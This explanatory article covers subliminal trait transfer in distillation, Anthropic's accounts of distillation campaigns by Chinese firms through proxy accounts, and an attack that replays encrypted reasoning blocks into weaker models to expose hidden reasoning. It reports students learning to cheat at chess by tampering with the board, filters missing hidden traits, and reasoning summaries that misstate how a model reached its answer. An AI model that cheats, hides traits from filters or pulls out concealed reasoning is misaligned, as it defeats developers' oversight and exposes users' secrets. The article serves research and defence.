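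Forty passes over the same 10,000 lists did not have the same effect as adding more lists. That matters for distillation, where the datasets are usually large. But Feng and colleagues report each student's result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a best case than to what an ordinary training run would produce.

### Cheating, triggers and skills

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the tendency to cheat, a worse trait than a harmless preference for an animal. They had models play chess against a strong engine, where the only way to win was to tamper with the game, for instance by overwriting the board. They altered a Qwen model's internal activations until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, had it write 100,000 lists of numbers, and trained three student models on them.

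The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. To check whether training on numbers was enough to make a model cheat, the researchers trained other students on lists from the unaltered model and from models altered in random directions. None of these tried to cheat in more than 7.3% of games. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat far more often than any control.

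These students learned from the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position, which an outsider usually can't get. In another of the paper's experiments, which shows how much these probabilities help, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that learned from the probabilities in 90,000 lists of numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. A student that learned from text alone needed 4.5 million lists to reach a peak of 17.0%, and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

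Skills can pass too, with similar limits. When a teacher model had learned to count letters in phrases, students trained only on the text of its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% accuracy at counting. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a student that saw only text learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average.

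### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. The proof of a simplified version takes only a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the logits for some prompt respond to small changes in the weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

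$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The student moves towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the teacher's logits on that prompt at all. The derivation doesn't depend on what the prompt is about. With the cross-entropy loss from the first section, the token probabilities enter as weights in the middle of the expression, but the sign stays the same.

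For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its score for "owl" is $a + b$, and its score for a certain number is $a + 2b$. Training the teacher to favour owls raises both weights to 0.1, which also raises its score for the number to 0.3. The student starts with the same weights of 0 and trains only to match the teacher's score for the number. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, one step changes its weights to 0.03 and 0.06, which raises its score for "owl" from 0 to 0.09. Anyone inspecting the training data would find only the number's score of 0.3. If a student from another family scores "owl" as $a - b$ instead, the same step lowers that score by 0.03.

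Real training breaks most of the theorem's conditions. It takes thousands of steps, and $J$ changes along the way. Common optimizers rescale the step for each weight, so the student no longer moves exactly along the gradient. Sampled text matches the teacher's probabilities only on average, and the filter removes some of it. When the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its weights are identical to the student's, so $\Delta$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, it gives only the direction of the student's change, not the size, so it is consistent with results as different as 3% and 87%.

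### Transfer between different models

When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4.1, the teacher's preference for owls didn't transfer. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. A student from the Nemotron family, trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, reached 9.5% accuracy, while a control student reached 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

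Tang and colleagues looked for the limits of this rule using Pythia, a family of small open models. Its versions have different starting weights and the same training data in different orders. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that had a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. For these students, they measured how far the probability of naming the animal rose above the control.

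| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, another open family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest share is well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require shared starting weights, but the typical effect nearly vanishes without them. The effect also shrinks a lot when the models differ only in the order of their training data, so in practice "the same start" means the same finished base model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

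The rule is weaker when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also let students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of the explanation is that the student could still see the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear", even though the text never mentioned bears. When the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. A provider that returns token scores may therefore expose a preference that its text doesn't show.

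### What carries the trait

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. If $h$ is the activation that a prompt $x$ produces, the vector for a trait is the average shift that the trait's system prompt causes:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\right]$$

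When the researchers cancelled this vector inside the teacher while it wrote numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the system prompt and added the vector instead, students trained on the numbers still acquired the trait. The students' activations had shifted in a similar direction. This fills the gap that the theorem leaves for prompted teachers, because training can build into the student's weights a shift that the teacher got from its prompt.

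The account also predicts failures. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers made the model prefer the animal. Vectors are also specific to a model: steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait. A single vector probably doesn't fully explain how skills are passed on, though. On the random-network task, Dubiński and colleagues found a vector that matched their best student on familiar inputs but did much worse on inputs in between.

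Other researchers have looked for the signal in the data. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that about 10% of the tokens are divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourite animals would continue the list differently. Hiding these tokens from the student's training largely stops the transfer. Tang and colleagues used artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but 5% to 36% in OLMo, which is closer to the result of the shuffling control in GPT-4.1 nano. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also reports that random noise in the weights shared by teacher and student strengthens the transfer, as one would expect if the transfer relies on accidental links between numbers and animals.

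### What this means for filters

Content filters have nothing to detect in a sequence like "654, 823, 571", and neither do the classifiers that providers run on requests and replies. A stricter definition of forbidden content wouldn't help, because the experiments already delete everything except numbers.

Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which teacher models with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism answered everyday instructions. A language model that knew the target then removed any answer with even a subtle sign of it. The preference still reached student models, including some from other model families. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often identify them by reading, so a better filter might have caught them. Still, the experiment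 shows that having different base weights from the teacher doesn't protect a student from preferences passed on through prose, as it mostly does with numbers.

Weckbecker and colleagues tried filters that don't rely on the meaning of the data. Their methods use gradients to estimate how strongly each piece of training data pushes the student towards naming a given animal. They tested three open models with three animals each. Hiding the highest-scoring tokens from training worked to some extent with the best method, but removing whole lists was unreliable and did almost nothing for most animals in OLMo. Hiding the divergence tokens mostly worked better, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with extra teachers that have other preferences. To use the gradient methods, a developer must know which trait to look for, and developers worried about hidden traits usually don't.

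Testing the finished student avoids having to read the data, but it can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a wolf prompt, using Qwen's standard system prompt during training. The student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with that system prompt but only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

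The effect requires shared weights, which limits who can exploit it through data that shows no readable trace of the trait. A company that trains its own base model on Claude's outputs should acquire few of Claude's hidden traits this way. Open models are more exposed, because anyone can download one, give a copy some trait and publish its harmless-looking output for others to train on. The trait could then pass to student models built on the same base. Developers face a similar risk when they train one version of a model on the output of another.

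### The teacher's training data, seen through a student

An older kind of experiment also shows information crossing between unrelated examples. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether distillation hides the teacher's training data. Some privacy researchers had hoped it would, since the student never sees those data.

Their test was membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The attacker trains many models of their own, half with the example and half without. They record the score that each gives to the example's correct label and fit a bell curve to each half. For a new model that gives the score $s$, they compute

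$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

A high value suggests that the example was in the training set. To attack a student, the attacker first runs the whole distillation process on their own models. On average, the attack was weaker on students than on teachers, but distillation gave many examples almost no protection. For 5% of the images in a collection of small labelled photographs, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points.

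The researchers then designed an attack that never shows the target example to the model under attack. It uses the teacher's predictions on other images and multiplies the ratios from the most informative ones. With ten other images, the attack correctly guessed whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red tones, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot rated them as slightly more bird-like.

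This attack required training 4,000 models, and the attacker must already have the photograph, so the attack can confirm a suspicion but can't extract unknown data. The students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the results also apply to copied models: a copier can examine their own student for signs of the teacher's training data without querying the teacher about those data, so monitoring at the provider would not catch it. They recommend removing near-duplicates between the two training sets and suggest training the teacher with differential privacy, which provably limits how much any single example can influence the model.

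## The campaigns to copy Claude, and how they were noticed

Companies that copy a commercial model usually want its skills, so they send it requests that call for those skills. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (requests with their replies) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

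Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three companies bought access from the operators of proxy networks.

### What the companies asked for

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and ways to answer politically sensitive questions without upsetting censors | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
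| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the coordination of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

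DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but it used Claude in two ways that don't need many exchanges. In one, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. A student model can train on this plausible reconstruction, even though it may differ from how Claude would have reasoned.

In the other, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. A program can't easily judge the quality of a legal memo the way it can check a sum, so the developer writes a list of criteria and asks a strong model to score the student's attempts. Suppose the student writes four memos and Claude gives them 3, 8, 5 and 4 points out of ten. A common training method subtracts the average, here 5, from each score, which gives −2, +3, 0 and −1. Training then makes the second memo more likely and the first less likely. The student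 learns from one score per attempt and never has to imitate Claude's text.

Metadata that leads to a named researcher is strong evidence of who ran a campaign, if Anthropic read it correctly, but a match with a product plan is weak evidence by itself, because many companies were building coding agents at the time. Anthropic says it had high confidence in all three identifications, based on IP addresses, metadata and infrastructure. It also says other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own platforms.

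### Why no single request gave them away

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A bank or a student could have an ordinary reason to send such a prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

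The traffic of a single account can look just as ordinary. On average, each account had

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670$$

exchanges. If an agent needs forty tool calls to repair a program, and each call takes one exchange, 670 exchanges are about 17 repairs. A programmer could get through that in a week. The average does hide large differences. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each of them must have averaged at least 3,400.

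Pooling the accounts changes what a provider can see. Suppose that 2% of ordinary requests ask for step-by-step data analysis, and that a copier mixes in enough other traffic to keep the share on its own accounts down to 4%. An honest account with 100 requests will contain two of these on average, and a copier's account four. But about one honest account in seven will also contain four or more, just by chance, so a rule that flagged such accounts would be useless. For a pool of $N$ accounts with $n$ requests each, the gap between the copier's expected count and the honest one, measured in standard deviations, is

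$$d = (p_1 - p_0)\sqrt{\frac{Nn}{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

where $p_0$ is the honest share and $p_1$ the copier's. For a single account, $d$ is 1.4. For 500 accounts it is 32, and chance no longer explains anything.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes we already know which 500 accounts belong together, which is the hard part. Other signals help identify them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which a program spreads requests across many accounts so that the work goes faster and no account attracts attention. Each signal can have an innocent explanation. Two accounts on one credit card may belong to a small firm, and thousands of accounts with the same prompt structure may belong to customers of the same app. But few innocent groups would share payment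 methods, prompt structure and timing, and also focus narrowly on whatever is most useful for training a model.

Older detectors worked on one client at a time. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published PRADA in 2019 to protect image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. For each new picture from a client, PRADA measured the distance to the client's most similar earlier picture with the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary photographs. Copiers at the time made many of their pictures by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA raised an alarm when the distortion was too large. Juuti and colleagues reported that it caught every earlier attack without a false alarm.

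That test assumes that a copier uses one account and sends queries that look artificial. Someone with thousands of accounts can spread near-duplicate queries across them, so that no single account's history contains two similar ones. The prompts in the Claude campaigns were also ordinary text that a customer might have written. PRADA could in principle run on a pool of accounts, but the provider would still have to work out which accounts to pool.

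Proxy operators make copying harder to detect. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the operator replaced it. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted include only those it found. It has built tools to detect coordinated accounts but has not published their catch rate or false positive rate.

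### The campaigns after February

In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
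| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The sum is about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February figure. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic spent the months in between building tools to find this traffic.

Alibaba used a crude method, adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. At the peak, it had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to 860 per account. A daily limit on each account might have caught some of them.

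Moonshot's campaign was much harder to detect. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed Claude's replies to the customers, who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than a casual chatbot user might send.

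The requests also came from real people with their own purposes, so they no longer shared a repeated template or a narrow focus. One Kimi user, an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state company, pasted in code and live passwords. No classifier would flag that as a prompt designed to extract training data, because nobody designed it for that purpose. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

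DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests on to Claude, choosing from those that showed signs of coming from an outside coding tool, such as Anthropic's own Claude Code. Both companies also recovered hidden reasoning by replaying encrypted blocks. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude afterwards to produce training data, and didn't show the users Claude's replies. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect such sessions, since most of the traffic began as the trial was ending. The timing fits that explanation, but a free trial is also a normal way to launch a model.

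Shared proxy networks also make it harder to tell who sent a request. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators may therefore trace a group of accounts to a reseller without learning which customer sent a given request. To identify the customer, they need something in the request itself, such as the metadata that identified DeepSeek's researchers in February. Copiers seem to have learned this, because Help Net Security lists removing identifying information from requests among their current methods.

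Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. It can also demand proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling or of being in an unsupported country. Such bans may not last. In a separate case, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and it helped take down the platform's relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

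### Conversations that somebody else collected

A copier can avoid contact with the provider by buying transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training data included exchanges with Claude from outside vendors. These came from people who had used Claude through apps or routing services that logged their conversations and sold them. Operators of proxy services also often save exchanges without telling users.

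A programmer might ask Claude to fix a date parser through such an app. Her request is genuine, and she uses the reply. The app's owner pays with their own card, the customers keep normal hours, and the prompts share a template, as every other app's do. None of the signals that exposed the February campaigns are present, because nobody is extracting anything during the exchange. The copying begins when the owner sells the log, and it happens on a machine that Anthropic can't see.

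According to Anthropic, MiniMax opened its own reselling business through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations. A reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for hiding who owns the service.

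Anthropic can still act against resellers that serve forbidden regions or pay with stolen cards, but no check on traffic can catch a service that breaks neither rule and quietly keeps its logs. This gap also affects the totals in the table, because a vendor can sell the same log to five companies when Anthropic has counted its exchanges only once, as ordinary use, or has never looked at them.

Someone who buys logs can't choose the questions and has to throw away whatever is trivial or wrong. Logs also can't be used to grade a student model's new attempts, so anyone who wants Claude as a grader still has to send it requests. For training coding agents, though, a few million real repairs with all their tool calls might well be better material than made-up prompts.

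### The American government's warning

In their joint advisory, published the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. StepFun isn't in Anthropic's account, and Xiaomi and SenseTime aren't in the agencies' list.

Proxy services of this kind are known as "transfer stations". The agencies add that when one route is blocked, copiers use software that switches to another, such as a cloud platform. Some copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams, because a monthly subscription costs far less than the same usage at API prices. A subscription that processes as much text as a whole company would is therefore another signal. If companies share what they find, as the agencies recommend, pooling can cover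 accounts at several companies instead of one.

The dates in at least one passage of the advisory can't all be right. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of its models.

### What outsiders can confirm

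Anthropic supplied the numbers of exchanges and accounts, the link from each campaign to a company, the purpose of the traffic, and details such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and Moonshot's relaying of its customers. Anthropic says it shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, who may have been able to check some of this, but the public can't. In September, Anthropic published web domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app business, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns.

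The totals also cover more than the collection of training data, so the 151 million exchanges didn't necessarily yield as many training examples. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build its research infrastructure as well as to collect reasoning, and that most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up text it had already collected. Moonshot's total may include replies that went to customers and were never used for training. All of these uses broke Anthropic's rules.

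Anthropic has interests here beyond protecting its product. It supports American limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that distillation explains a significant part of the Chinese companies' progress. If so, that progress doesn't prove that the chip limits have failed. Anthropic's interests are no reason to think the counts are false, but the counts alone aren't enough to support its claim about progress.

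Other evidence supports this account without confirming its details. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported attacks in February, and that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to Congress in which OpenAI described Chinese firms using third-party routers to get around its restrictions. These rival companies share a grievance and an interest in complaining about it. The agencies' advisory is stronger evidence, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own findings.

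The most independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in November 2026. It found that Chinese researchers described distillation quite openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages. The review shows that the practice is widespread, but these examples involve small, academic-style datasets from OpenAI's models and don't show who was behind any fraudulent account at Anthropic.

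### The Chinese reply and the charge of hypocrisy

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. When the White House made a similar claim in a memo in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that after the September advisory, China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models". Chinese officials seem to have been less dismissive in private. According to a US official cited by The Straits Times, the Chinese side at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promises.

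American critics have questioned Anthropic's right to complain, since AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data on a massive scale and had paid multibillion-dollar settlements for it, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). Musk is hardly a neutral judge, since his own company has distilled OpenAI's models, but the complaint still has some merit. If Anthropic can fairly learn from text that others produced, it needs to explain why Moonshot can't. The use of fake identities and stolen payment cards is one reason, but it only makes the way access was gained wrongful, not the learning itself.

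*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) bases a legal argument on that distinction. American copyright law doesn't treat an AI system as an author, so a developer generally can't claim to own the model's replies. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but anyone with an account can get the replies. Sokhansanj concludes that distillation itself isn't theft under current law, and that governments should act against the false accounts and the evasion of bans, which may violate computer fraud law.

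He wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain the full reasoning that a developer keeps private, but he saw no evidence that this was happening. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained such reasoning. If the report is true, the trade secret argument is stronger for that reasoning than for ordinary replies.

### How much the copies helped

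Security officials care less about whether distillation is theft than about whether it works. Sokhansanj asks how much it contributes to the threat from Chinese models, citing DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models but had only 150,000 exchanges with Claude in the February figures, compared with MiniMax's 13 million. If copying Claude were the main source of strength, one would expect MiniMax's models to be stronger than DeepSeek's.

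The argument is weaker than it was in July. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, and the agencies say DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok, whose traffic Anthropic can't see. A small number of exchanges can also have a large effect, as Alpaca showed with 52,000 examples. But traffic from July 2026 can't explain how DeepSeek first became a leading company.

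People close to the matter also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. The Straits Times reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, suggested in April that the gains may not last as detection improves. The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too much on their own method would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

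Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation improves dangerous skills, whether safeguards survive it, and whether freely available models would have given the copier the same help. Anthropic says it has already done some of this work. It reports that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, and that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges hardly touched those subjects. It published no figures for either finding, so other researchers can't yet compare the gains with what a student model would have learned from an open model.

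## How hidden reasoning was recovered from encrypted blocks

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from encrypted text that Anthropic's servers had sent to users. OpenAI and Google also sent users hidden reasoning in encrypted form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that all three companies' systems shared a flaw that let anyone with one of these encrypted blocks get a model to write out the block's contents in plain text.

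### Why providers send out what they want to hide

Providers hide reasoning mainly because others could use it to train copies of their models. They also train models to keep harmful information out of answers, but are wary of training the reasoning, because that could make it less useful for monitoring the model. The reasoning can therefore contain harmful information that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues got Claude Opus 4.8, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, to reason about how thieves steal certain cars. Its answer contained only advice for carmakers, but the recovered reasoning listed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

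An agent's task can take dozens of turns, and the model works better if it can read its earlier reasoning at each one. Keeping that reasoning on the provider's server would be the safest way to hide it, but many APIs keep no record of a conversation between requests, and some customers use a mode in which the provider retains none of their data. In these cases, the user's software has to store the reasoning and send it back with the rest of the conversation in each request, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026).

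The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning before sending it. The user's software can't read the block, but returns it with the next request, and the server decrypts it and puts the text back in front of the model. The usual tool for this is authenticated encryption. If $r$ is the reasoning and $K$ is the provider's secret key, the server computes

$$(c, t) = E_K(n, a, r)$$

Here $c$ is the encrypted text, $n$ is a number that the server uses only once, and $a$ is the associated data, such as a version number, which anyone can read. The tag $t$ is a short code computed from the rest of the block. When the block comes back, the server checks the tag and rejects the block if any character has changed.

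This prevents users from reading the reasoning or rewriting it to steer the model. The provider also doesn't have to store millions of traces. None of the three companies has published the details, but the blocks fit this description. Green noticed that the blocks grew when the model thought for longer, and that changing any of the encrypted part produced an error.

A valid tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, but not that the block belongs to the conversation it arrives in. To check that, the provider has to include the conversation in $a$ and compare it with the request.

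### Blocks that worked anywhere

Green tested this in May 2026 by sending unaltered blocks in other conversations and from other accounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted them. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for all users. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number. Green sent the encrypted block to a new session on a different account, and the model there produced the same number without being asked for it.

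Green got no further than that. When he told a model to keep something secret, it mostly did, even after he moved the block to a new session. He also found that encryption doesn't hide a block's length, which can reveal a secret. He had a model do a long calculation if a secret bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0, and could tell which it had done from the size of the block or the time the reply took. Each bit took ten trials, so this would be a very slow way to collect reasoning.

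Green reported both findings. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications. Green then published them, partly hoping someone else would get further.

Panfilov and colleagues did so by finding models that were easier to persuade. Companies train their strongest models heavily to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but put less of this training into small, cheap ones. In early July 2026, a block could cross three boundaries:

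| Where a block still worked | What this made possible |
|---|---|
| In another conversation | Asking about the reasoning in a setting of the attacker's choosing |
| From another user's account | Decoding blocks in logs that other people had published |
| With another model from the same provider | Getting a weaker model to repeat a stronger one's reasoning |

In the earlier example of a model repairing a program, a copier asks Opus 4.8 to find the fault and receives the corrected code, a short summary and an encrypted block of its reasoning. The copier includes the block in a new conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. The server decrypts the block, since both models use the same key, and Haiku receives the text as if it were its own earlier reasoning. The copier then asks Haiku to write it out. Nobody has asked Opus to reveal its reasoning, so its training to refuse doesn't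 apply, and a check on requests to Opus would find only a question about a broken program.

Almost every Claude model the researchers tested could use the others' blocks. Claude Fable 5 was the exception. Its blocks worked only with Fable 5 itself, so it was evidently possible to restrict blocks to the model that produced them. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all earlier GPT generations, and the Gemini models accepted one another's.

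With Haiku, the same request worked throughout the main test, but with OpenAI's small model the researchers had to vary their requests and try repeatedly. At Haiku's prices, they calculate that decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would cost only about $720, or seven cents per trace. That excludes the cost of generating the reasoning, which a copier can avoid by taking blocks from public logs.

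### How closely the copies matched

A model that repeats a long text can skip parts or make things up, and the researchers had no original traces to compare with. They used length instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for hidden reasoning by the token and report the number of tokens with each reply. For each model, Panfilov and colleagues collected the reasoning on 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. They recovered the text, fed it back to the model that had produced the reasoning, and noted how many tokens the API counted. The measure is the ratio

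$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens in the recovered text}}{\text{tokens the provider reported}}$$

For most problems the two counts were close, so $\rho$ was near 1. That rules out the most obvious failure, in which the small model writes a summary, because a 600-token summary of a 6,000-token trace would give a $\rho$ of 0.1.

The test can't distinguish an exact copy from a paraphrase of the same length, though. A recovered trace of 6,000 tokens with 300 wrong ones would still score 1, and if the errors fell on the numbers in a calculation, the trace might be poor training data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't verify every token.

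The researchers recovered 704 private items, including passwords and keys, from the hidden reasoning in published logs of real users' sessions. Of these, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation. If the small model saw only the encrypted block, it could hardly have guessed a random key that matched the log. So at least some passages were recovered accurately, although this is little evidence that long stretches of mathematics were too.

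The recovered text also sometimes did not match the summaries that providers show users. On one competition problem about a pentagon, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution, but in the recovered trace the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, 60, before working anything out. A student model trained on the summary would learn a tidier method than the teacher used, and a user who relies on the summary to monitor the model would be misled about how it got the answer.

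### What published logs gave away

Programmers and researchers often publish their agents' logs so that others can check or continue the work. Many of these logs still contain the encrypted blocks, which look like harmless strings of random characters. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these logs from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. They decoded 315,320 blocks, an average of 47 per log, and used a language model to search the decoded text for private information.

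The researchers found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, which give software access to paid services. Private data appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks but 4.9% of the sessions. Some of the personal information, including a passport and payment card, belonged to a person invented for a benchmark. Sessions from real users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. The researchers deleted all of these after counting them.

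Secrets often ended up in the encrypted blocks because users had asked the agent to clean up a session. When a user asks an agent to remove every secret before publication, the model rereads the conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, lists the values it has to remove. The user then publishes a log that looks clean but still contains the full list in its encrypted blocks. Users can't read the blocks to check for this and can only delete them. Panfilov and colleagues recommend doing so for any log of a session that involved private data.

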